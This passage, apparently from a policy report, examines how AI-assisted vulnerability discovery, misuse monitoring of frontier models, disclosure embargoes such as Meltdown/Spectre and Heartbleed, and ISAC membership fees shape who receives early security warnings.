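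The system should work well against outsiders with stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. In such cases the customer is a victim and has a strong reason to act on the alert. Anthropic previously offered no comparable check across sessions for customers with zero data retention.

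Customer review of alerts is less reliable against the customer's own employees. A security team can investigate a colleague in another department, but the people with the most permissive cyber access often work in the security team. Unless the customer sends alerts to somebody outside that team, a dishonest tester may be able to review alerts about their own work. Legitimate testing also produces alerts because it resembles an attack, so a reviewer has to know whether the target's owner agreed to the test before dismissing one.

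EFS is weakest when the organisation itself is responsible for the abuse, because the suspect then reviews the evidence. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that customers review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic would know that an alert had been triggered, but it could not check the customer's explanation against the transcripts. The spyware vendors were in a similar position, because they needed an accused customer to share its logs. Unlike them, Anthropic gets automatic alerts, and repeated alerts could justify closing the account even if Anthropic never saw a conversation.

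The arrangement also moves some of the work to the customer. Anthropic does not charge for EFS and expects the storage to cost little, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank already employs people to do this, but a small company that wants the same confidentiality may have nobody available to read alerts outside working hours.

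In August, OpenAI introduced a similar option for storing data on customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack. Metz reports that the company is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. This would protect customers from a curious or compromised provider, but it would also stop OpenAI's staff from reviewing suspicious requests. Any detection of misuse would have to happen automatically inside the protected system or in the customer's own records.

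### Tracing outputs and suspending accounts

If monitoring misses the abuse, a leaked report or an exploit used in an attack may still reveal it. A developer that keeps logs can compare the report or exploit with recent outputs, but it usually deletes unflagged outputs after 30 days. Under EFS, the customer would have to make the comparison.

A developer or vendor could also mark the material it hands out. For example, it could word each recipient's copy of a vulnerability report slightly differently, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the person who received it. This would not work if the recipient rewrote the report before leaking it. Marks in code are easier to lose, because users routinely edit code to make it work. Neither Anthropic's public programme guide nor OpenAI's participant terms provides for such marks.

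According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic's public dashboard lists a hash for each flaw that Anthropic reports to software maintainers. The hash is a short code computed from the report's text, and publishing it does not disclose the flaw. Once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. This helps to prove what Anthropic knew and when, but it cannot identify who leaked a report.

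Suspending an account limits the damage from leaks and misuse, but it can also hurt an innocent customer. A developer has to cut off a stolen account, even though the owner may need the model to investigate the theft. When the case is less clear, both companies can restrict what an account may do instead of closing it.

### What participants agree to

The terms OpenAI published for organisations in August and Anthropic's current programme guide cover many of the same topics. Members of Anthropic's programme also accept fuller terms when they apply, so a term missing from the guide may still appear in those.

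| Term | Anthropic's guide | OpenAI's participant terms |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | The organisation's own systems, plus independent bug bounty research within the bounty's rules; red teams confirm advance approval for each test | Approved defensive purposes; no testing of live systems without permission |
| Sharing | Separate approval for each service or product offered to customers | No sharing or sale of credentials or capabilities without written consent |
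| Incident reporting | No duty stated | Immediate notice of known or reasonably suspected unauthorised access or misuse |
| Audit | No right of inspection stated; the programme relies on data retention and monitoring | No audit clause; OpenAI can demand documents or assurances |
| Revocation | Can narrow or withdraw access after activity that violates its policies | Can suspend or end access without a refund when it judges this necessary for safety or security |

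The main gap is that neither document provides for outside audits. An auditor could visit a testing firm, choose ten tests at random and ask to see the system owner's written permission for each one. This could catch an unauthorised test that looked normal in the logs. Without such audits, the developer largely depends on the customer's word that the target agreed.

OpenAI's rules on honesty are stricter. A customer must report material changes to the information in its application, and a false statement is a material breach of its agreement. Government customers may not use their special access for offensive operations, phishing or sabotage. OpenAI does not require government agencies to cover third parties' claims if the law does not let them agree to do so.

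A contract can also restrict too much. Glasswing partners initially worked under terms that limited what they could tell outsiders about their findings. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed these terms on 18 May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners could now share findings with other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Quartz (2026) described pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that the restrictions could disadvantage smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive on 18 May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. The old terms made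 leaks less likely, but they could have kept warnings from people running the same vulnerable software.

### What a breach costs the user

The most certain penalty is losing access, which would be serious for a testing firm that had built its business around the model but would matter little to someone who wanted one exploit and already had it.

OpenAI requires customers to cover third parties' claims with no cap, which could cost a customer much more. But this requirement protects OpenAI and its affiliates, and the victim is not a party to the contract. Before bringing a claim, a victim would have to discover who carried out the attack and that the attacker had used OpenAI's model. Few victims could do this without OpenAI's records.

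In a hypothetical case, a testing firm could earn $500,000 from a break-in that the target had not authorised, and had a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If the chance of being caught were 50%, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore strengthen a contract more than harsher wording can.

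Contractual penalties deter large customers more than small ones. A bank could pay a $10 million penalty and would also fear for its reputation and licence. A two-person company with few assets would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so the rest of the penalty would not deter its owners. This gives developers another reason to prefer large customers, even when a small firm's work is equally valuable. Criminal law applies to small firms, and the L3Harris manager's seven-year sentence was a heavier penalty than most contracts could impose, but prosecutors also need evidence of who was responsible.

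Uncapped liability may also discourage customers from reporting suspected misuse, even though OpenAI's terms require them to, because a company that discovers a theft may worry that its report will be used against it. Limiting liability for customers who reported promptly and had followed the security rules would make early reports more likely, but the published terms contain no such protection.

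### Running the model on a defender's behalf

A developer can avoid many of these problems by giving defenders the results without giving them the model. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, already works this way for business customers. In October Anthropic added OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. A volunteer maintainer who could not meet the Red Team tier's requirements can therefore have her code examined by a comparable model. Anthropic also launched a programme that sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

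Other companies can also provide the service if Anthropic approves them to run a managed service. Anthropic requires the provider's staff to review the work before the customer receives it. The provider must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide on applications in about a week. Security vendors offer a looser version of this arrangement. Cymulate, a security testing company, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its researchers use Anthropic's models to improve its platform, but its customers never interact with the models directly.

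When the provider runs the model and gives customers only the findings, customers cannot prompt it to attack a stranger, which prevents this kind of misuse almost completely. There are also fewer accounts to steal. The remaining risk is at the provider, where staff can still abuse their access and the records become more valuable with each customer. A company that scans 500 hospitals holds a list of weaknesses in all 500, and one leak could expose them together. The provider also has to confirm that the customer owns the code, because otherwise an attacker could submit somebody else's and receive a list of its flaws.

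A managed service suits a scheduled scan better than an attack in progress, when investigators need to ask the model one question after another, as OpenCode's team did. The customer also has to let an outsider examine its systems, which may raise the same objections as data retention. And the provider chooses whom to help first, so favouritism can persist even though nobody applies for the model itself. Funding can help providers reach more organisations. In August Anthropic promised $35 million in credits, partly for organisations working to patch open-source projects.

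Repair will probably limit these services more than access does. Anthropic's count of Glasswing findings came from 33 reports, and ETV Bharat says fewer than half of the organisations shared how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. A service that scans thousands of projects adds to the repair backlog unless it also checks its findings and writes usable patches. In its 2 November dashboard update, Anthropic reduced three totals, including the number of flaws it had reported to maintainers, because many reports duplicated its other findings. A maintainer who receives a duplicate may have to read both reports to see that they describe the same flaw.

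## Unequal early warning under vulnerability embargoes

In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that coordinated disclosure was "largely a solved problem" when one researcher reports a flaw to one vendor. Manion led vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle such reports. He considered the problem unsolved when one flaw affects many companies. Someone then has to choose which of them learn about it during the embargo, and the rest start work only when the flaw becomes public and attackers can read about it too.

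### How an embargo with many parties works

The finder usually sets the publication date, and the vendors it contacts decide whom else to tell. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over both jobs, but vendors do not have to use one. In Manion's scheme, the first notices go to the vendors that made the faulty component, and the next to companies that build it into their own products. In rare cases a third round reaches cloud providers, operators of essential services and government response teams, which cannot repair the flaw but have to install the repair or advise others about it.

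Recipients do not all learn the same amount. A chip maker needs the full details to design a repair, while a computer manufacturer may need only an update and instructions for testing it.

Every recipient adds people who might talk, mailboxes that an intruder might read and, in some countries, a government that can demand the information. The length of notice matters as much as the number of recipients. To compare three ways of giving notice, suppose each company has a 0.1% chance of leaking in every month it knows of a flaw. This figure is invented.

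| Who gets notice | Company-months of knowledge | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 companies for seven months | 70 | 7% |
| 210 companies for seven months | 1,470 | 77% |
| 10 companies for seven months, 200 more for the last two weeks | 170 | 16% |

Giving 200 more companies two weeks' notice roughly doubles the risk of a leak, while giving them seven months' notice multiplies it by eleven. The added companies may be less discreet than the original ten, so the 16% estimate is probably too low. The calculation still supports Manion's advice that an embargo with more parties should be shorter.

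A long embargo also creates problems for the vendors who know about the vulnerability. They finish their patches at different times, and one that is ready early must either leave its customers exposed or publish a patch that attackers can study.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Meltdown and Spectre, two related groups of flaws, let a malicious program infer secrets such as passwords from traces that this early work leaves in the processor's fast memory. Cloud companies were particularly exposed because one customer could spy on another who shared the same machine.

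Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, reported the problem to chip makers in June 2017. Kim (2018) told the Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* that Arm, which designs processors for other companies to make, learned of it on 1 June. Within ten days, Arm told the customers that design their own processors around its architecture, because only they could check those designs.

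Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have meant the end of August. It extended the deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to a letter from the chip maker AMD that AppleInsider described. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, told an audience in 2018 that the people who maintain the core of Linux heard rumours on 25 October. He said they heard them only because another operating-system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them, eWeek reported. On 29 November Intel notified some computer manufacturers under a confidentiality agreement, according to a leaked memo cited in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018).

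By then, information about the flaws was already leaking. Manion said it began appearing in public in November. Linux developers work in the open, and outsiders noticed a large, unexplained change to the way the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The Register published a story on 2 January, and Google released the details the next day, six days ahead of schedule. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* attributes the early publication to experts who worked out that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw.

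The embargo continued briefly after the information was no longer secret. On 3 January a FreeBSD developer reminded members of a mailing list, archived by Google Groups (2018), that the project was still under embargo and would probably not make an official statement yet. Someone had already posted purported working attack code in the same discussion.

### Who was told and who was not

Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all knew about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws before publication, answered questions from a House committee. Intel had also told selected customers. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, confirmed that it had prepared before publication. A person familiar with Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, said it also had early notice, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a reprint of a Wall Street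 Journal report. John Thune, who chaired the Senate hearing in July 2018, said his committee had confirmed that Huawei had early notice too, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

Smaller cloud companies, CERT/CC and the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), which advises the public on such flaws, learned of Meltdown and Spectre from the news. The White House's senior cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known in advance either. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes Thune as saying that only IBM reported contacting the US government beforehand. It is unclear which office IBM contacted, since officials at the Department of Homeland Security, US-CERT's parent department, said they found out on 3 January.

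Operating-system projects received unequal warning of Meltdown and Spectre. Kroah-Hartman said Intel had dealt separately with the Linux companies SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, told Oracle nothing and left out Debian, a volunteer-run distribution that many servers use. FreeBSD, another free operating system, was first briefed in late December, according to its security team's message *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (Tetlow, 2018).

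Intel's early notice to Chinese companies drew the most attention in Washington, where senators worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before American officials did. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security firm, said it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because Chinese authorities monitor such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had shared the information was speculative and baseless, and security researchers told the Wall Street Journal that there was no evidence of misuse. Intel could hardly have protected Lenovo's or Alibaba's customers without telling those companies something, but it could have told them later.

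### The reasons for a small circle

Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter of 31 January that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help to build, test or install fixes, because telling others would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the work. It considered the danger to power stations and similar sites low because most industrial control systems don't run unfamiliar programs. It had also planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws were published early, before it had done so.

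Google described itself as a neutral finder of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. It had told the chip makers and left them to decide whether to inform the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. AMD told nobody else, and the software companies pointed to the chip makers, so no company was responsible for checking whether anyone had been left out. Google was less neutral than it claimed, since its own cloud business had months to prepare while smaller rivals had none. There is no evidence that it chose the arrangement for that reason.

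Intel's claim that a wider circle would not have helped is weakest for Linux. The Linux vendors, kept apart, each produced a different solution to the same problem, according to Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*. Intel let them talk to each other only in the last week of December, after what Kroah-Hartman called yelling and pleading, according to MacSurfer's *Linus Torvalds talks frankly about Intel security bugs*. Although 70 days passed between the first rumours and publication, the developers had only about a week of normal teamwork. In a January message archived by Openwall (2018), Kroah-Hartman wrote that they would have fixed Meltdown sooner if it had been "semi-public".

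He had a grievance, but Intel's later behaviour supports him. When another processor flaw, L1TF, came up later in 2018, Intel told the Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other. In the message *Handling of embargoed security issues*, kernel developer Gleixner (2018) still mentions some minor problems with bringing in key people.

Intel's argument is stronger for operators of essential services, which could not have written a fix. But Arm changed its mind about a similar group, the customers that manufacture its finished designs. It had waited until January to tell them, because Arm itself would supply their fixes. For the next variant, it told the affected customers in this group about a month before publication, to give them more time to put the fixes in place.

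Even by Intel's account, the plan for briefing governments was limited. The embargo was to last more than seven months, yet six days before it was due to end, Intel had still not briefed US-CERT. Manion noted that Microsoft had a programme giving approved governments five days' warning, which would also have come too late. Some still found Intel's caution reasonable. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, told the Wall Street Journal that a company in Intel's position would tell as few people as possible.

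### What the uninformed lost

Arm had 216 days between the first report and publication. FreeBSD was supposed to get about two weeks' notice and lost six days of that. Tung reported in *Meltdown-Spectre* that FreeBSD could not tell its users when to expect a patch. Bryan Cantrill, the technology chief of the cloud company Joyent, complained that others had "a six-month head start". DigitalOcean was still testing a fix for its customers on 19 January, 16 days after publication, and Rackspace had several teams working on one later that month. These companies ran shared machines, where the flaws were most dangerous, so Intel's rule of telling those who could help excluded some of the parties with the most to protect.

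The lack of warning also affected public advice. US-CERT first pointed people to an advisory that described a new processor as the only complete fix. This was nearly correct, since Manion also said that fully fixing most of the flaws required new hardware, but few organisations could follow the advice. The agency later told users to install patches.

Early notice did not guarantee a good repair. Intel's first updates made some computers unstable, and a Windows 7 update let any user take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it fixed. Manion blamed the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, the lack of time. The companies with the longest notice made some of these mistakes, so it is unclear how much a few more weeks would have helped the smaller ones.

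The embargo gave Microsoft, Google and Amazon time to protect most of their cloud customers before the details came out, and the companies knew of no attack that used the flaws before then. Kim said researchers saw an increase in malicious code of this kind only after publication. The evidence is incomplete because Arm cannot detect whether anyone has exploited the flaws, but an embargo of some length was clearly worth having.

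The case for keeping the group so small is weaker. The early publication happened because outsiders could see the repair work, and no public account attributes it to a company leaking the information. A group half the size would still have had to change Linux in public. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but "tuned too far" towards preventing early disclosure. In tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, he knew of no leaks by US government response teams and only a few by organisations CERT/CC had notified. He was defending his own organisation's practice, and his count would miss a quiet leak to a spy agency. Still, the record is long, and Intel offered no comparable evidence for the risk it described.

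### Heartbleed

Heartbleed shows how much a few days can matter. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt connections, and it let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory. A Google researcher reported it to the OpenSSL project on 1 April 2014. The project brought publication forward to 7 April after learning that Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, had also found the flaw, reasoning that others might too.

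Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other companies, had protected their networks by then. Yahoo and Amazon's cloud had not, and the next day people were extracting Yahoo users' passwords from its servers. Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, got the details too late to have a patch ready. The embargo lasted less than a week, so nobody had months of advance warning. But attackers could exploit this flaw without first getting a program onto the target's machine, which Meltdown required, so being a day late was much more dangerous.

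No published rule explained why some companies had early notice and others did not. The news seems to have spread through personal contacts, which favour companies whose engineers already know whoever found the flaw. In September 2014 the OpenSSL project adopted a policy on advance notice of serious flaws. It gives priority to makers of operating systems that include OpenSSL and forbids recipients from advertising their early notice as a selling point.

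### KRACK and OpenBSD

Mathy Vanhoef, a Belgian researcher, found KRACK, a way to interfere with the encryption of Wi-Fi networks, and told the OpenBSD project about it on 15 July 2017. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, objected to withholding a finished patch, and Vanhoef let the project release one without explaining it. OpenBSD did so on 30 August. Publication of the attack was then postponed to 16 October, so the patch was public for 47 days while most vendors' customers had no fix.

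Vanhoef later called letting OpenBSD patch early a mistake, since someone could have worked out the flaw from the patch, and said OpenBSD would get notice closer to the end of future embargoes. OpenBSD's developers replied that he had agreed to the early patch. There is no public evidence that attackers learned anything from it, and OpenBSD's users were protected weeks earlier.

Manion cited this case in explaining that a coordinator may withhold notice from a vendor whose disclosure policy does not fit the embargo. The rule is based on conduct, regardless of size, but in practice it is easier to apply to a small project. Microsoft also released its KRACK fix early and without explanation, on 10 October, though the exposure lasted six days, compared with 47 in the case Manion cited. A coordinator that punished Microsoft with late notice would leave most of the world's laptops unpatched, so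 it has little choice but to keep notifying the company.

### Rules meant to limit favouritism

The Linux distributions have the strictest rules. They share a private mailing list called linux-distros, which the Openwall project hosts under a public policy. To join, a distribution needs users outside its organisation, a public record of fixing security flaws promptly for at least a year, and someone already trusted in the community to vouch for it. Members may use what they learn only to prepare fixes for their users, apart from rare steps to protect systems those users depend on. An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, after which the person who reported the flaw must publish the details.

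These rules depend more on a record of repairs than on money, so a volunteer project such as Debian can meet them. But applicants need someone to vouch for them, which helps the well connected. Cloud companies can join only if they maintain a Linux distribution, so Amazon, which has its own, is eligible and DigitalOcean is not. The limit on use is meant to stop Amazon from quietly protecting its own cloud first, but the other members cannot check whether it complies.

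The whole Meltdown embargo could not have fit within the list's 14-day limit, because the chip makers needed longer than that to design a repair. But they could have notified the list on 26 December, which would have given every member two weeks before the planned disclosure date. This would have somewhat raised the risk of a leak and disrupted the holidays.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published broader guidelines for cases with many parties in June 2017, the month Google reported Meltdown. FIRST advises vendors to know who depends on their products, build contacts before they need them, bring in a coordinator when the number of parties grows, and prepare for early publication. The guidelines don't specify who must be notified and carry no penalty for ignoring them.

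Intel's letter shows how little such guidance can bind a company. Intel listed CERT/CC's own disclosure guide among the standards it had followed, though it told CERT/CC nothing. It also cited FIRST's system for scoring the severity of flaws, which has no bearing on whom to tell. Manion said existing guidance already provided for informing governments sooner. Senators discussed requiring suppliers to do so, but Thune preferred a solution without legislation, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

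In 2019 the Linux developers wrote their own procedure for handling undisclosed hardware flaws. A vendor reports the flaw to a small team, which opens an encrypted mailing list for that incident and adds the developers it needs. The vendor should also name every other organisation that knows about the flaw or ought to know. Everyone on the list can then see who is missing, which nobody could do in 2017.

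### Flaws that AI users find in bulk

Most flaws that privileged AI users find will not need an embargo group as large as Meltdown's. A flaw in one program usually concerns only its maintainer, and the ordinary two-party procedure covers it. The lessons of 2017 apply when the flaw is in shared code. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that allowed an attacker to forge the certificates that identify genuine websites. The library's maintainers have since repaired it, but a device maker must still build the new version into its own software and deliver it to customers, and it depends on others for any early warning.

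The larger change is that there are now many more embargoes. Meltdown was a single secret, and the companies that were told about it at least knew they shared it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the spring of 2026, and by late May it had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. The maintainers could not fix flaws they didn't know about, and the disclosure clock would not normally have started, because it starts with the report. Anthropic was trying to report the flaws quickly, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Slowing down is fair to the maintainers, but it leaves their users exposed for longer to flaws the users don't know about.

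Each partner with access to the model can also create embargoes. Suppose a bank scans its software and finds a flaw in a free library that thousands of other companies use. It can protect its own systems that afternoon and report the flaw to the maintainer the next day. Cloudflare similarly protected its own systems before Heartbleed became public, and few people would want the bank to wait. But a bank that can run such scans every week regularly gets early warning without being on anyone's embargo list. Two partners may also find the same flaw and, without knowing about each other, agree on different publication dates with the maintainer. No public evidence shows how often partners get early warning this way or agree on conflicting dates.

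The linux-distros list also limits embargoes to two weeks, the average time Anthropic reported for patching a serious flaw. If a finder told the list about flaws as soon as it found them, the embargo would often end before a patch was ready, so the list is useful mainly when a fix is nearly done.

The lesson that carries over most directly concerns silent patches, in which maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, as OpenBSD did. Anthropic uses Claude to search for such fixes so that it can count them. An attacker with a similar model could run the same search to find flaws that remain on machines nobody has updated. In 2017, outsiders needed weeks to connect a strange change in Linux with a flaw in processors. If a model can easily do this for every change in a popular project, the embargo effectively ends when the first patch appears, and any company that has not heard by then will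 be late in protecting its systems.

Independent discovery shortens embargoes further. Several groups of researchers, including one at Graz University of Technology, found Meltdown or Spectre without Google's help, according to the FreeBSD Foundation (2018). Codenomicon also found Heartbleed independently. Those discoveries took rare skill, but thousands of people can now ask similar models to examine the same code. Anthropic gives this as its reason for setting shorter deadlines from January 2027. Easier discovery also makes it harder to justify warning only a small group early. If an attacker is likely to find the flaw within weeks, leaving out a company like Joyent harms that company just as much but does less to keep the flaw secret.

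The Linux developers' rule of naming everyone who knows would be harder to apply here, because a live list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Finders could apply it afterwards, by publishing with each flaw when they found it, when they reported it and which organisations had notice. Anthropic's public hashes already let outsiders confirm that a report existed on a given day. Naming the recipients as well would show whether the same large companies keep being told first.

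## Fees and membership tiers in threat-intelligence sharing

A company that is not on an embargo list can still buy a form of early warning by joining an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) or paying a commercial service for alerts. Members and subscribers hear of threats before outsiders do, so the fees and the rules for each tier partly determine who has time to prepare.

### What members get and why they pay

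An ISAC collects reports of attacks from its members, and its analysts turn them into alerts and advice for the whole group. FS-ISAC, which serves banks and other financial firms, also provides secure chat, exercises and support for members under attack.

Membership fees help pay for analysts and round-the-clock monitoring, which are expensive. In 2025 the US government began withdrawing its support for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, then spent more than $1 million a month to keep the services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. Fees also limit free-riding, because members that benefit from others' reports without reporting anything themselves at least contribute to the cost of the analysts.

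Members also find it easier to speak openly in a closed group. A bank may not want to describe a break-in where its regulator can read it, and FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* keep regulators out of its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems. A fee helps to keep the group small, but paying it doesn't show that a member can keep information confidential.

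FS-ISAC's membership page shows no prices. A FS-ISAC leaflet says that dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. The page does show what each of its nine tiers received in 2025:

| FS-ISAC tier | Logins to the alert service | Regional threat calls, twice a month | Automated feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 (lowest) | 1 and 3 | No | No |
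| 6 | 4 | No | At extra cost |
| 5 and 4 | 10 and 25 | Yes | At extra cost |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 50, 75 and 100 | Yes | Included |
| S (highest) | Unlimited | Yes | Included |

An automated feed sends technical signs of an attack to a member's security software. Firms in the two lowest tiers get alerts, reports and chat, but their staff have to act on the alerts by hand. Larger firms also have more say in the organisation. Only firms in tier 4 and above can join the committees that set regional threat levels, and only security chiefs from tier 3 and above attend the monthly meetings. Tiers 7 and 8 are open only to institutions in North America, so a small bank elsewhere apparently has to join at tier 6 or higher.

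Other ISACs also charge by size but reduce the service less for smaller members. Health-ISAC gives all nine of its tiers the same benefits. RH-ISAC, which serves retail and hospitality companies, charges up to $44,000 a year and does not limit how many people can log in. Space ISAC's membership for businesses with revenue under $3 million includes vulnerability disclosures but only one portal account and no place in its analysts' working group.

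### Fees for small and large members

Health-ISAC's annual fees rise from $2,400 for organisations with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more. The Multi-State ISAC's prices run from at most $1,495 for governments with annual budgets under $25 million to $29,995 for those above $1 billion, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. The last column of this table uses an invented figure, that every member spends 0.3% of its revenue or budget on security, though small organisations may well spend a different share from large ones.

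| Member | Annual fee | Fee per $1 million of revenue or budget | Share of security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with $10 million in revenue (Health-ISAC) | $2,400 | $240 | 8% |
| Health company with $250 billion in revenue (Health-ISAC) | $95,000 | $0.38 | 0.013% |
| Town with a $10 million budget (Multi-State ISAC) | $1,495 | $150 | 5% |
| State with a $10 billion budget (Multi-State ISAC) | $29,995 | $3 | 0.1% |

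The large health company has 25,000 times the clinic's revenue but pays only about 40 times its fee. The difference is even greater for the smallest organisations. Health-ISAC has members with revenue below $1 million, according to one of its brochures, and a $2,400 fee would be 80% of the security spending of a clinic with $1 million in revenue.

Health-ISAC charged nonprofits half price under an older fee schedule and now offers them special rates that the current schedule does not list. Between the two schedules, the price for a company with revenue above $100 billion rose from $60,000 to $95,000, while the lowest price stayed the same.

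The fee is also only part of the cost of membership. If an analyst costs $80,000 a year, again an invented figure, and spends a tenth of their time reading and acting on alerts, that work costs $8,000, more than three times the clinic's fee. A lower fee would not help a clinic that has nobody to do this work.

### Paying for CERT/CC's warnings

In 2001 two groups that handled vulnerability reports began offering early warnings to paying members. In February the Internet Software Consortium announced an early-warning forum for users of BIND, its software for translating website names into numerical addresses. Members would pay an undisclosed fee, according to BetaNews' *Software Firm Rolls Out Security Hole Early-Warning System* (2001).

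The second scheme was more controversial because it involved CERT/CC, which received $3.5 million a year from US government agencies. CERT/CC usually waited 45 days before publishing a flaw but gave government agencies detailed warnings earlier. In April a trade association and CERT/CC's parent institute launched the Internet Security Alliance, whose members would also get early warnings. InternetNews' *Groups: Pay Us for a Heads-up on Security Threats* (2001) reported fees of $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on the member's revenue. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* gave an upper limit of $50,000 and stressed that companies paid the Alliance, not CERT/CC.

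One objection was that a publicly funded body was giving paying customers preferential treatment. CERT/CC responded in a fact sheet, reproduced in International Information Programs' *New Private-Sector Internet Security Alliance Launched* (2001). CERT/CC said that the institute could work for private companies as long as the government did not pay for that work, and that the fees would cover the extra staff. The free public advisories and the 45-day policy would continue. Members had to sign non-disclosure agreements and would lose their membership if they broke them.

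A company that did not pay would hear from CERT/CC no later than before, which answers the charge that CERT/CC was taking something away from the public. But its paying competitors would now hear earlier, with up to 45 days to protect themselves. Brian Martin, who helped to run the security site Attrition.org, complained instead that CERT/CC often learned of threats from public mailing lists at the same time as everyone else, in which case members were paying for very little.

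The most damaging objection came from a supplier of the information, Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), a firm with 11 employees. Around the start of 2003, NGSS discovered that CERT/CC had shared six of its findings before the vendor had patches ready. Its co-founder, Mark Litchfield, learned of this when the vendor told him that government departments had been in touch. He told InternetNews, in *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, that he would send CERT/CC nothing more until it signed an agreement not to share his reports with paying sponsors. He also said the Alliance charged $25,000 for full membership and paid CERT/CC as much as $70,000.

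Jeff Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, replied that its policy had been public for more than two years. The policy allowed early warnings to anyone who could contribute to the solution and had a trusted relationship with CERT/CC. He also argued that people who run important systems need time to defend them. This is a reasonable argument for warning a telephone company, but a weaker one for warning full Alliance members such as FedEx and Boeing, which could protect their own networks but could not usually repair another company's product.

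NGSS had published 49 alerts in 2002 and had another 28 waiting, so CERT/CC stood to lose a productive source. Selling early warnings can therefore reduce the supply of information, because people who report flaws for free may not want someone else to sell their reports. The complaints also created an opportunity for competitors. *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus* describes a rival warning service that launched during the dispute.

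### The Multi-State ISAC after federal funding ended

The Multi-State ISAC began to charge for services that had been free, the reverse of what CERT/CC had done. It had received federal money since 2005, and state and local governments had paid nothing to join. On 6 March 2025 the US government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and incident response. The rest of the funding ended on 30 September, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, argued that its new approach would give communities of every size direct access to the help they needed, as reported in Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025).

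The Multi-State ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a drop of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. More than half of the remaining members, 2,895 organisations, belonged because their state had bought a membership for all its localities. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) counted 11 states with such a membership in February, and by June there were 15.

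Affordability explains only part of the loss of members. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Many governments had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees were introduced. Kentucky, however, left because it decided, after reviewing its own programmes, that membership was not worth the money. John Gilligan, the Center's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that keeping almost half of the states was a "huge success" in the circumstances, and that the results were close to the Center's projections.

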